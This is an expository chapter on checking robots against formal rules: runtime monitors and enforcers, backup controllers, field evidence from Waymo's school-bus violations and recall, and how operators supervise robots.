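A passive monitor is the easiest to add because it can't interfere with the robot. In *SENTIL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) tested whether such a monitor could keep up with a real autonomous car. They installed a Raspberry Pi 4, a computer costing about $55, in the boot and gave it 60 rules on matters such as lane keeping, following distance and the predicted chance of a collision. The car then drove 87 kilometres on public roads in two hours.

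Sensor data arrived 85 times a second, so the monitor had 11.76 milliseconds to check all 60 rules before the next batch. It took 9.57 milliseconds on average and 11.09 at worst, and met the deadline in all 612,000 cycles. If checking time grows in proportion to the number of rules, the slowest cycle would have missed the deadline with 64 rules.

The monitor reported 23 violations, three of them in dense, merging traffic when the estimated chance of avoiding a collision fell too low. The drive is good evidence that cheap hardware can monitor a long list of rules in real time. But Quansah and Bonnah report no independent check of the alarms, so the drive does not show how many were correct or how many violations the monitor missed.

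### Blocking commands

ROSMonitoring is a tool for robots that use ROS, the Robot Operating System, in which separate software components exchange messages. It places monitors between the components and sends each message to an "oracle", a program that checks it against the rules. Because the oracle is separate, engineers can change its logic without changing the robot. The monitor can log violations or block messages that break a rule.

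The first version of ROSMonitoring covered only streams of messages, such as sensor readings. Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues extended it in 2024 to requests that need a reply. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) added long-running tasks, such as driving to another room, which ROS calls actions.

Actions are harder to filter because deleting a message can cause further problems. If the monitor deletes a request, the component that sent it waits for an answer that never comes, so the monitor must return a proper refusal. Once a task has started, deleting its progress reports hides the task without stopping it, so the monitor must send a cancellation.

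Paltrinieri and Ferrando tried this on a simulated wheeled robot with an arm. Separate programs controlled the wheels and the arm, and neither had a full picture of what the other was doing. Three rules coordinated them:

- The robot may start driving only if its arm is folded or in a carrying position.
- It may not accept a new arm movement while driving.
- It may not accept a command to open its gripper while driving.

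In one scenario, the robot picked up a box and, two metres into a five-metre trip, received a command to open the gripper. It dropped the box when running without the monitor, but refused the command and kept driving when running with it. In the other scenario, the monitor blocked an arm movement in the same way. Both trips began with the arm in a permitted position, so neither tested whether the monitor would stop the robot from setting off.

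The three rules also leave a gap. Suppose the robot accepts an arm command, and a driving request arrives while the arm is still folded. The rules permit the drive because the arm is folded, and they permit the arm command because it came before the trip. The arm then unfolds while the robot is moving, and no rule is broken. To close the gap, the rules would have to restrict the arm's position throughout the trip or forbid driving while an arm task is active.

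Filtering also takes time. In a benchmark of very short tasks, with an oracle that approved everything, monitoring made the median run 6.5 times slower. The largest runs, with 400 tasks, went from about 0.9 seconds to 8.8. The median delay per task was between about 5 and 17 milliseconds, depending on how much data the task produced. That could affect a robot that issues many brief commands, but would hardly affect one that spends a minute driving to a room.

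### Delaying and adding commands

Blocking commands isn't enough when the danger comes from a missing one. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an enforcer that can also delay commands and insert new ones. In its example, a car with a faulty cruise control must stay more than 10 metres behind the car in front. It starts 95 metres behind at 10 m/s, while the car in front travels at a steady 13.9 m/s.

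The enforcer divides the distance into zones with different permitted commands, and allows acceleration only at 100 metres or more. The controller sends commands once a second, but the enforcer also predicts what will happen between commands.

| Time | Controller's command | Enforcer's response | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 s | Accelerate | Delays it until 1.29 s | The gap is still below 100 metres |
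| 5.22 s | None | Inserts "hold speed" | The gap has fallen below 100 metres again |
| 9.00 s | Accelerate | Suppresses it | The gap is 79 metres |
| 10.67 s | None | Inserts "decelerate" | The car is about to leave the zone for holding its speed |

The car kept its distance with the enforcer running, but without it the gap eventually fell below 10 metres. The enforcer took 4.67 milliseconds on average to respond to each event. These results come from one simulated scenario, and Sarwar and colleagues leave tests on physical hardware to future work.

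They also state that such enforcement is possible only if, from every situation that satisfies the rule, some action leads to another situation that satisfies it. This resembles the controllability condition for computed supervisors, and a robot's physical limits can easily make it fail. A car closing at 10 m/s that can brake at 3 m/s² needs 10²/(2 × 3), or about 17 metres, to match the speed of the car in front. If the gap is only 20 metres, no command can keep it above 10 metres. The enforcer therefore has to act well before the rule is at risk. The zones achieve this, but they also made the enforcer delay the first acceleration when the car was slower than the one in front and the gap was growing.

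### Enforcing a care robot's rules

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* applies enforcement to the nine SLEEC rules for the diabetes-care robot. Its system, SLEEC@run.time, translates sensor data into the conditions used in the rules, such as "the user is not exercising". A rule engine then determines what the robot must do, and another component converts the result into tasks that override the robot's current plan.

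The researchers generated 750 test cases with random combinations of conditions and listed the correct response to each. The system chose the correct response in all 750, taking 76.1 milliseconds on average and 104 at most. The rule engine took only 1.68 milliseconds of the average, and processing and passing data between programs took most of the rest. In tests with larger, artificial sets of rules, the engine's time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but the care robot has only about 23 clauses.

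These results came from a small wheeled robot running a test program that supplied the conditions directly, without using sensors. The experiment therefore tested whether the software executes the rules, not whether a camera can tell that a patient has stopped exercising.

A robot that follows its rules correctly also reproduces any fault in them. After each exercise, the robot must wait a minute and then show the next one. The rule has three exceptions. If the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages them. If it has already encouraged them, it asks how they want to continue. If the exercise has caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. In the formal version, each exception applies only if all the earlier ones do. If a patient finished every repetition but strained a muscle on the last one, the robot would therefore show the next exercise, and this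 behaviour would pass the test. The researchers chose this order so that the robot would try encouragement before interrupting.

The researchers also demonstrated the exercise rule on ARI, a real humanoid robot. That prototype does not yet implement time limits. Another rule requires the robot to wake a sleeping patient for a meal within five minutes or else alert a nurse. Without a timer, the robot could not determine when to stop trying and alert the nurse.

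### Switching to a backup controller

Engineers can pair a capable but unpredictable controller, such as a neural network, with a simple, verified one. A switch transfers control to the simple controller when the robot gets too close to breaking a rule. This arrangement is often called the Simplex architecture.

The switch has to act while the backup can still succeed. Suppose an ordinary planner chooses the robot's errands and the backup does nothing except drive to the charging station. The switch checks once a minute, and errands use 0.5% of the battery per minute. If c is the highest cost of a trip to the station from anywhere the robot could be at the next check, the backup must take over when

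b − 0.5 − c < 20.

The switch happens just below 22.5% if c is 2%, and just below 27.5% if c is 7%. The robot can therefore work longer near its station than a fixed 30% limit would allow, and the battery stays above 20% however badly the planner performs.

This argument depends on the backup being able to finish its job. A closed fire door, for example, could block the route to the station. For a moving robot, the usual backup is to stop, which is safe in most corridors but not on a level crossing, and a two-legged robot can't stop safely just by cutting its power. The switch also needs a wider margin for returning control to the planner than for taking it away, or the robot may flip back and forth between the planner and the backup.

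### Comparing the robot with its certificate

Robots wear out and their surroundings change, so the facts behind an approval can stop being true even if the rules stay the same. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018), Fisher, Collins and colleagues proposed a model-based supervisor to monitor for such changes. They argue that certification often assumes a finite set of hazards, identifiable in advance and unchanging over the system's life, and that this assumption is doubtful for a complex autonomous system.

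One design gives the robot two descriptions to check itself against. The self model describes the robot's parts and how each should behave. The safety model contains the limits and assumptions from the certification process, such as those in the safety case. For example, the self model might specify that a sensor sends 20 updates a second. If the rate drops to 10, the supervisor can infer that the sensor is faulty and then notify the operator, change the mission or rely on other sensors. A sensor that sends wrong data at the right rate is harder to detect, but the supervisor may detect it if the self model also describes the expected data.

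The "self-certification" design only detects when the robot has left its certified limits, or is about to, and is meant to stop the problem getting worse. It isn't designed to return the robot to a certified condition. The name is slightly misleading, because the robot doesn't approve itself.

For example, R1's battery rules are based on the assumption that 10% of the charge is enough to reach the station. As the battery ages, the longest trip might start to use 12%. A monitor for the 20% rule would report nothing until the robot arrived from that trip with 18%. A supervisor that recorded the charge used on every trip could detect the figure rising towards 10% months earlier, but only if the safety model included the assumption.

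### Wrong sensor readings

All these arrangements, like the braking monitor, depend on readings that can be wrong. One remedy is to include the likely error in the rule. To do this, SENTIL's users first record a sensor's readings alongside the true values and fit a statistical distribution to the errors. While the robot runs, the monitor turns each reading into many possible true values and tests the rule on all of them. The share that passes estimates the probability that the robot is keeping the rule.

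Suppose a robot must stay a metre from people, and its distance errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. A simple monitor would accept a reading of 1.02 metres, but under this error model the chance that the person is at least a metre away is only about 66%. For 99% confidence, the reading would have to be about 1.12 metres.

Quansah and Bonnah also ran SENTIL with the Apollo driving software in a simulated city. At a crowded junction, the car was within its 30-centimetre limit for lane position, but uncertainty about where pedestrians would go reduced its estimated chance of avoiding a collision over the next ten seconds to 94%, below the required 99%. The alarm made the car slow down and leave more room, and the estimate recovered within 1.8 seconds.

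An error model covers only the kinds of error in its calibration data. For example, a model that adjusts measured distances can't correct for a person the camera doesn't detect, because there is no distance to adjust.

### Monitoring learned perception

Many newer robots use a neural network to convert each camera image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar scenes. They don't explicitly calculate distances and positions, so a rule such as "don't drop the object before reaching the box" has no obvious variable to test, and engineers would normally have to train an extra detector for it.

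*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that tests image embeddings directly. An engineer supplies reference images of a situation, and the monitor treats the situation as present if the current image's embedding is within a threshold distance ε of the nearest reference image's embedding. These judgements replace ordinary conditions in a temporal logic formula.

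In one example, the references show an object that the robot has not grasped, and the rule requires it to stay ungrasped. Four successive images had distances of 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. Only the fourth exceeded ε, which was set at 0.409, and the monitor reported a violation at that image, when the gripper had taken hold of the object.

A higher threshold misses fewer real events but produces more false detections. Kapoor and colleagues offer a method for limiting the misses. They take n recorded demonstrations and find, for each one, the largest distance at which the situation was really present. They sort these distances and use the kth smallest as the threshold, where

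k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

and α is the acceptable rate of misses. With 99 demonstrations and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th distance. For a new demonstration of the same kind, there is then at least a 90% chance that the threshold is high enough. The guarantee doesn't extend to different conditions, such as a ward with unfamiliar lighting.

In a simulated driving task, this method raised the share of events that the monitor detected from 83% to 93%, but lowered the share of its detections that were correct from 87% to 79%.

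On recordings of real robot arms, the monitor achieved an average F1 score of 0.81 and got the order of the steps right in four of five episodes. A small vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, scored 0.39 on the same recordings, but it dates from 2024, so its score is weak evidence of what current models could do. On a simulated sorting task, the monitor scored only 0.59. Results at this level could help engineers find suspicious moments in a recording, but they are too weak for a monitor that is someone's only protection.

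### False alarms and late ones

Even a low error rate produces many false alarms if the monitor checks often. A monitor that checks once a second and is wrong 0.1% of the time will raise about 29 false alarms in an eight-hour shift. Engineers can require a violation to persist for several checks before the monitor responds, but this delays real alarms. It also filters out only some of the false ones, because consecutive camera images tend to contain the same mistake.

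Some false alarms occur because messages from different components reach the monitor out of order, rather than because of the sensors. Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues monitored the battery software of a firefighting drone, in which one component reports the charge and another reports whether the level is healthy, low or critical. A status report often reached the monitor before the reading it described, so the monitor wrongly reported violations in every run.

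Sorting the messages by the time they were sent removed the errors but made the monitor slower. To be sure of the order, the monitor waited until it had at least one message from every source. One source sent messages only when the battery status changed, so after the initial messages, those from the other sources piled up until the charge fell to 40%. In a badly designed system, the monitor can wait for a message that the robot won't send until the monitor releases another, so both stop. Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues had to rearrange the drone's software to avoid this. They recommend sorting for safety-critical systems that can tolerate a delay, but many situations in which a robot could hurt someone don't allow for one.

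A delay matters more the faster a robot moves. SLEEC@run.time takes 76 milliseconds on average, during which a robot at walking pace travels about 8 centimetres and a car at 30 m/s travels more than two metres. This delay is short enough for deciding whether to wake a patient, but collision avoidance needs a separate, quicker mechanism.

### Harmful interventions and faulty monitors

An intervention can be dangerous. If a monitor cancels a task while the robot is lifting a patient, stopping halfway may be worse than finishing. The design of SLEEC@run.time requires the robot to reach a stable state before it changes what it is doing. This is sensible for an exercise session, but when the new task is an emergency, somebody has to decide how long the robot may take to reach that state.

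Filters can also block messages that a robot needs in order to comply with a rule. Some oracles divide "not yet known" into two verdicts, according to whether the rule is satisfied at the moment. ROSMonitoring 2.0 refuses requests that need a reply if the verdict is "not satisfied at the moment". Suppose a robot is required to recharge and asks another component for a route to the station. The rule is still unsatisfied because the robot hasn't recharged yet, so the filter would refuse the request. Engineers can avoid this by filtering only on definite violations, or by exempting the messages that lead to compliance.

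The monitor is also software and may contain faults. The usual reply is that it is much smaller than the robot's main software, so engineers can verify it more thoroughly. Quansah and Bonnah verified the core of SENTIL, which finds the smallest safety margin in a moving window of time. Suppose the margins arrive in the order 5, 3, 4. When 3 arrives, the monitor can discard 5, because 5 is larger and will leave the window sooner, so it can never be the smallest again. It must keep 4, which will become the smallest when 3 leaves. They proved that this shortcut always gives the same answer as searching the entire window, and checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. The proof doesn't cover the model of sensor errors or the wording of the 60 rules.

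A monitor can also crash. If a passive monitor stops, the robot carries on unsupervised, possibly without anyone noticing. If a filter stops, commands no longer reach the motors, which may be just as dangerous for a drone in flight. A supervisor with a self model could treat the monitor as another component and raise an alarm when its regular reports stop. An authority can test this quite easily by switching the monitor off during a trial and watching the robot.

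## What records from deployed robots show

A runtime monitor sends its results to whoever runs the robot, usually the company whose conduct is in question. An authority that wants to know how approved robots behave therefore also needs incident reports, recordings, accounts from outside witnesses and recall records. These come from robots in ordinary use, but each type captures only some violations.

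In 2025 and 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped to let children on or off.

### A clear rule and one news report

Under section 545.066 of the Texas Transportation Code, a driver who approaches a stopped school bus with its stop signals on must stop and stay stopped. Leaving aside exceptions, such as a bus driver waving traffic on, the formal rule is roughly

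□(bus signalling → ¬pass the bus).

This requirement is a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense. It also contains no vague words like "sufficient", so a camera on the bus can record nearly everything needed to judge compliance.

The US regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into Waymo on 17 October 2025 with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which lists one incident from a media report and none from the manufacturer. In that incident, on 22 September, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it, past the extended stop arm and near children who were getting off. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

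NHTSA's standing order on automated vehicles requires companies to report crashes, so it didn't cover the Atlanta car, which hadn't hit anything. The order works much better after a collision. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. A reporting threshold based on injury or towing, like those disputed in the UN rules, would also exclude a car that illegally passes a bus without hitting anyone.

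### Cameras on the buses

The Atlanta case prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review its own footage. Its bus drivers had not reported any problems with Waymo cars, but the cameras had recorded several, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, every bus in the district has cameras, and software sends recordings of suspected violations to a contractor, whose staff remove the doubtful ones. School district police then decide whether each remaining recording shows a violation and, if so, mail a citation to the vehicle's registered owner.

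The Austin school district found 19 school bus violations by Waymo cars between 19 August and 14 November 2025 (dates from FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*). The district's lawyers put the average at 1.5 a week in a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). One car had driven past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

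School bus cameras are valuable because they record a violation even if the car's own software fails to recognise the stop signals. But the published violations don't show how many times Waymo cars stopped correctly, and the cameras don't help check compliance with most other traffic rules.

An incident on 12 January 2026 shows why an investigator needs both records. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal accident investigator, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. The car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms.

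In the bus footage alone, the car appears to stop and then drive on without outside input. Its exchange with the remote assistant shows that a person gave it the wrong answer. That is still a failure of the system as a whole, and regulators treat it as one. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a list of questions to Waymo, defines the system under investigation to include anything "on or off the vehicle" that contributes to its operation. NHTSA also asked for video of any remote assistance and the criteria for letting a car proceed.

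### Two duties in conflict

Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which it submitted on 10 December 2025. Its software was designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. While a car waited for a school bus, the software could determine that the car was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and make it drive on to clear the path.

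The rules to stay stopped and to get out of the way are both reasonable, but they conflicted in these cases. The software should have ranked staying stopped above getting out of the way, but it did the reverse.

The feature was not new, but according to Waymo the fault appeared only after a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The company deployed that release widely in mid-September. An update to one component had therefore changed whether the car obeyed a rule that nobody had edited. Similarly, retraining a robot's skill can change what the robot does even though the skill keeps the same name.

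Waymo's own monitoring picked up an event on 22 September, and its engineers traced the fault in October while investigating a rise in the number of buses its vehicles passed. The company installed a correction on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. On 24 November, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had a suitable fix and would file a recall for it (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December.

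Waymo owned all 3,067 recalled vehicles and had already updated them, so the recall's main effect was to put the company's account of the defect on the public record and give NHTSA a specific remedy to assess.

That account doesn't seem to explain every violation. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. Even if all 12 came from Austin, seven of the district's 19 violations would be unexplained. Some of the Austin footage also dates from before the faulty release was in wide use. A recall report describes one defect, so an authority should check how many of the known violations that defect could have caused.

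### Did the fix work?

The Austin district decided by 20 November that Waymo's updates had not fixed the problem. In its letter, the district pointed out that five violations came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured it that the updates were in place. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo refused. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, told FOX 7 Austin that the company disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk.

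All the footage in the letter's count dates from 14 November or earlier, at least three days before Waymo finished updating the fleet. Some or all of the cars in those five violations may therefore still have had the old software, which makes the violations weaker evidence against the update. They do show that Waymo's assurance was premature.

Later violations are harder to dismiss. Waymo cars illegally passed Austin buses on 11, 13 and 19 December, then on 12 and 14 January. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reports that the NTSB added a case from 25 March to its investigation. A remote assistant's mistake caused the 12 January violation, so correcting how the software ranks its duties would not have prevented it.

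On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, which examines whether a remedy was adequate. It covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. The published counts differ in what they cover:

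| Who counted | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Austin school district | Violations from 19 August to 14 November 2025 | 19 |
| Austin school district | Violations from August 2025 to 12 January 2026 | 24 |
| Atlanta public schools | Violations reported in the press by November 2026 | 6 |
| Waymo | Citations it linked to the recalled fault | 12 |
| NHTSA | All incidents it identified | Confidential, but most came after 17 November 2025 |

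NHTSA's total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the filing. But if that total includes all 19 of Austin's early violations, NHTSA must know of at least 20 later ones, many more than the district had announced by January.

The fix may have lowered the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it, because the later period was much longer. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the three months before Waymo finished the update and 30 in the year after it. The monthly rate would have fallen from 6.7 to 2.5. Measuring the actual change requires the dates of the incidents and the number of stopped school buses the cars met. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered one.

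Waymo says it has greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but a car gets a citation only if someone records the violation and acts on it, and schools were closed for part of that time. The recall query was a month old in early December 2026, and the NTSB's conclusions may take longer. When the NTSB investigation began in January, the safety researcher Koopman expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

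The district could fine Waymo but not suspend its service. NHTSA has much stronger powers, but took nearly 13 months to go from its first investigation to a formal review of the remedy. During that time, protection for children depended largely on what Waymo was willing to do.

Waymo has accepted operating limits in other cases. After finding that its cars could drive into standing water on faster roads, it tightened their weather restrictions while it worked on a permanent remedy, according to a 2026 NHTSA recall notice. It also restricted motorway driving after finding that its cars could enter closed construction zones, according to another NHTSA notice. An authority can ask for temporary restrictions like these whenever the evidence for a fix is still weak.

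### Notices for cars without drivers

Austin could cite Waymo because the city's citations go to the vehicle's owner. Ordinary traffic tickets go to a driver, so police in San Bruno, California, had nobody to ticket when they stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn in September 2025.

California had already passed a law to close this gap. From July 2026, it allows a police officer to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer for an alleged traffic violation, even if the violation caused no crash. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which grants and can suspend permits for driverless cars.

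But an officer normally has to spot a violation before issuing a notice. The number of notices will depend on how many police are watching and how readily they issue them, as well as on how the cars drive. A low total would be weak evidence that the cars obey the law, especially for brief violations such as following too closely.

### Running formal rules over recorded traffic

Software can search recordings for violations that witnesses miss. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, wrote German traffic rules in temporal logic and evaluated them on a public dataset of recorded traffic. The same formulas apply to every vehicle, so researchers can use them to compare automated cars with human drivers.

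The comparison depends on the numbers in the formulas. *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2024) describes a monitor that checks a provision of Chinese traffic law when the situation triggers it. Where the law is vague, the researchers use recorded human driving to choose the threshold for compliance. They tested the monitor on recordings of Chinese drivers and on a real vehicle. Some of them later worked on the proving-ground test of 20 driving systems.

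Choosing thresholds this way keeps a monitor from flagging normal driving as a violation, but it also partly determines how law-abiding people appear. If an engineer sets the minimum following distance so that 95% of recorded drivers keep it, the human violation rate in that dataset is 5% by construction. If the engineer instead chooses a distance that 80% of drivers keep, the rate becomes 20%, though nobody has driven differently. An automated car with a violation rate of 8% would look worse than people under the first threshold and much better under the second.

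The school-bus rule needs no such threshold, so counts of how often humans violate it are easier to interpret. An authority reading a violation rate for a vaguer rule should ask what threshold was used and what the results are at several other thresholds.

### Zero violations or a careful human?

Human drivers often break the school-bus rule. Pickford told FOX 7 Austin that the district had issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles passing its buses, of which 24 went to Waymo. In the incident on 12 January, five other vehicles also passed the bus. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers do this before deciding on the recall, and its chief safety officer said he was confident that Waymo's cars were safer around school buses than people are, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026).

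Waymo cars accounted for about 0.3% of the Austin violations, but that figure means little without their share of encounters with stopped buses. If they made up 1% of those encounters, they broke the rule about a third as often as other vehicles, but if they made up 0.1%, they broke it more than three times as often.

Pickford instead compared repeat citations. About 98% of drivers cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation, whereas Waymo kept receiving them. "The Waymos were not learning," he told the Texas Tribune (2026). The comparison is slightly unfair, because a taxi fleet meets far more buses than one commuter does and so has more chances to reoffend. But he is right that a fleet's errors differ from those of individual drivers, because every car with the same software can repeat the same mistake.

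Delivery drones can also repeat the same failure. On 1 October 2025, two Amazon drones flew into the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, within minutes of each other. Treating the crashes as independent would badly underestimate the risk to a third drone on the same route. A human benchmark based on average error rates leaves out this risk of repetition.

The Austin district wanted Waymo to guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The UN rules instead use a competent and careful human driver as their standard. For school buses, the two standards are almost the same, since a careful driver who sees a stop arm waits. The 7,000 violations by ordinary drivers are a poor guide to what a careful driver would do.

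The standards differ more for other rules. When another car cuts in, even an excellent driver is briefly too close to it. Counting this as a violation would penalise the automated car for someone else's manoeuvre and might lead it to brake dangerously hard. A better formal rule would give the car a few seconds to restore the gap.

No field record can prove that the violation rate is zero. By the 3/n calculation, 10,000 independent encounters with stopped buses and no violations would still be compatible with a true rate of 0.03%. An authority could reasonably require that the design have no known way to break the school-bus rule, and that the company find and correct the cause of every violation. It could then use the violation rate in service to judge whether those corrections are working. For rules that careful people sometimes have to break, it makes more sense to set a maximum rate and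 define the acceptable exceptions.

### Few crashes, broken rules

Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human benchmarks. That figure may be accurate, and it matters more to public safety than complying with any single traffic rule, but it is almost no evidence of whether the cars stop for school buses.

Collisions near school buses are rare even though violations are common. NHTSA counted 36 children struck and killed by other vehicles near school buses in the United States from 2014 to 2023, fewer than four a year. Austin's cameras alone have recorded thousands of illegal passes. A fleet could ignore the rule for a long time without hitting a child, and its overall crash rate would hardly change.

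The fault that led to Waymo's recall caused no collisions. Waymo told NHTSA that its cars' sensors still worked fully while passing a bus, so the cars could detect and avoid a child. That probably reduces the danger, but the rule against passing a stopped school bus exists because a child can step out from behind it too late for any driver or computer to stop. Even if Austin's 24 violations were independent and typical, the absence of a collision among them would only rule out a collision risk above about 12% per pass.

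## How human-robot interaction designs compare

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus in Austin because a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. The car's compliance with the law depended on that answer.

Many robots depend heavily on people. In some designs, an operator watches the robot and steps in when it has trouble. In others, a person and a robot share control or pass it back and forth. A third approach treats the conversation between person and robot as a program, which designers check against social norms before anyone uses it. Each approach leaves operators, users or designers to make decisions that an outside authority's rules could settle in advance.

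### Operators who watch and step in

In supervised autonomy, a person gives the robot its goals and the robot handles the details. Cheng and Zelinsky (2001), in *Supervised Autonomy*, built such a system for a small mobile robot with a camera. Their framework has five parts:

- self-preservation, which means that the robot avoids obstacles without instructions
- instructive feedback, which gives the operator the same camera images that the robot uses
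- qualitative instructions, such as "go forward" or "go through" a door
- qualitative explanations, which describe in similar terms what the robot has done
- a user interface for giving the instructions and displaying the feedback

Cheng and Zelinsky wanted to spare operators the strain of constantly watching and commanding a robot. If an obstacle appears while their robot is heading for a target, the robot goes around it or stops, then tries to continue. The operator doesn't have to notice the obstacle.

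Designs differ in how much they leave to the operator. *Autonomy*, a reference text on human-robot interaction, reproduces a ten-level scale by the engineer Tom Sheridan. At level 5, the computer acts only if the person approves. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto the action, and at level 7 the computer acts first and then informs the person. A veto's usefulness depends on how quickly and reliably operators notice problems.

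In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot exploring four tunnel systems. Everyone saw the same recorded run, which included a planned failure such as getting stuck in a narrow passage. Participants could intervene once per run by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to. The researchers then simulated what the robot would have done next and measured how much of the tunnels it covered.

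Human help generally improved coverage in three of the four tunnel systems, and the five most experienced people did best. The 11 novices stepped in earliest, while the others gave the robot more time to recover. With novices intervening, the area covered was not significantly different from what the robot covered alone. Yet the novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 on average, about the same as the experts' 6.8, while people with intermediate experience rated theirs at only 4.2. An authority approving operators should therefore test them rather than rely on their confidence.

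In the remaining tunnel system, the robot did better without help. Its planned mistake was to choose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one, and only a few participants noticed and corrected it. People may find it easier to notice that a robot has stopped than that it is moving smoothly in the wrong direction.

The study had few experts, and its statistics appear to treat each person's four runs as independent, which would make the differences look more certain than they are. Participants also knew they were looking for problems, so the results don't show how well an operator would concentrate through a long, uneventful shift.

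In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured how people reacted to a robot's errors in ordinary use. They put a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks, where it served people with no researcher present. It made 43 errors, some of them planned, in 39 sessions with 49 people. People reacted to 42 of the errors, on average 18.8 seconds after they could first have recognised the problem. A robot at walking pace would travel nearly 20 metres in that time. The standard deviation was 36.6 seconds, so some reactions came very late and many were probably much faster than the average.

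People who react to a robot's error don't always correct it. People physically helped the robot after 44% of errors, but some did the wrong thing and caused new errors because the robot could not recognise their help. Some also mistook normal behaviour, such as the robot's tight grip on a cup, for a fault. In six of the 13 sessions with more than one error, people lost interest and looked at their phones, read the consent forms or walked away. These people were customers waiting for a drink, and trained operators might well be more attentive.

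A robot could also detect its own errors from people's reactions. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) evaluates a system that monitors speech and facial movements for this purpose. The coffee study shows why this is difficult. People smiled after 60% of errors, but they also smiled in 62% of sessions while the robot was working normally. They grimaced only after errors, but after just 21% of them. The evaluation also counts only errors that participants reported and excludes anyone who reported none, so a system could score perfectly and still miss every error that people overlooked.

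Supervised autonomy is also meant to help when the supervisor has other work to do. In robot-assisted therapy for autistic children, therapists have often had to control the robot remotely. *How to Build a Supervised Autonomous System for Robot-Enhanced Therapy for Children* (Esteban, Baxter and colleagues, 2017) describes a more autonomous robot designed to reduce this work and make the therapy more consistent. But the paper's initial patient data came from sessions in which a person still controlled the robot, imitating the planned system, so the data could not show how often a therapist would catch the software's mistakes.

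### Sharing and trading control

In collaborative control, the robot can ask a person for help with perception or decisions. Fong (2002) describes the person and the robot as partners who exchange ideas and resolve differences through dialogue. For example, a robot that can't tell whether tall grass is an obstacle might send the operator a picture and ask.

Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003), in *Robot, Asker of Questions*, studied people using a robot of this kind. They found that dialogue helped users understand the robot's problems, but that human help is limited and the system has to manage it carefully. They studied users' strategies in depth instead of measuring workload, so the study doesn't show how often people gave the right answer.

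A few robots can take up nearly all of an operator's time. If each robot asks six questions an hour and each answer takes 90 seconds, one robot takes up nine minutes of the operator's hour and six robots take up 54. Questions that arrive together have to wait, and that delay is unacceptable for a care robot that must call an ambulance within four minutes.

Most participants in the tunnel study, especially novices, said they would prefer the robot to ask for help. But a robot can ask only about problems that its software detects, and the software did not detect a problem when it chose the wrong tunnel.

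Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2008), in *Adaptive Autonomy for a Human-Robot Architecture*, criticise collaborative control because the robot starts almost all the exchanges, leaving the operator little initiative. In their alternative, either can take the initiative, so both may try to control the same thing at once. They also consider conflicts with "procedures", including safety rules from regulators. Both the operator and the robot can break a procedure, so an authority that writes rules only for the robot covers only part of the system. A regulator may also change a procedure while the robot is following it.

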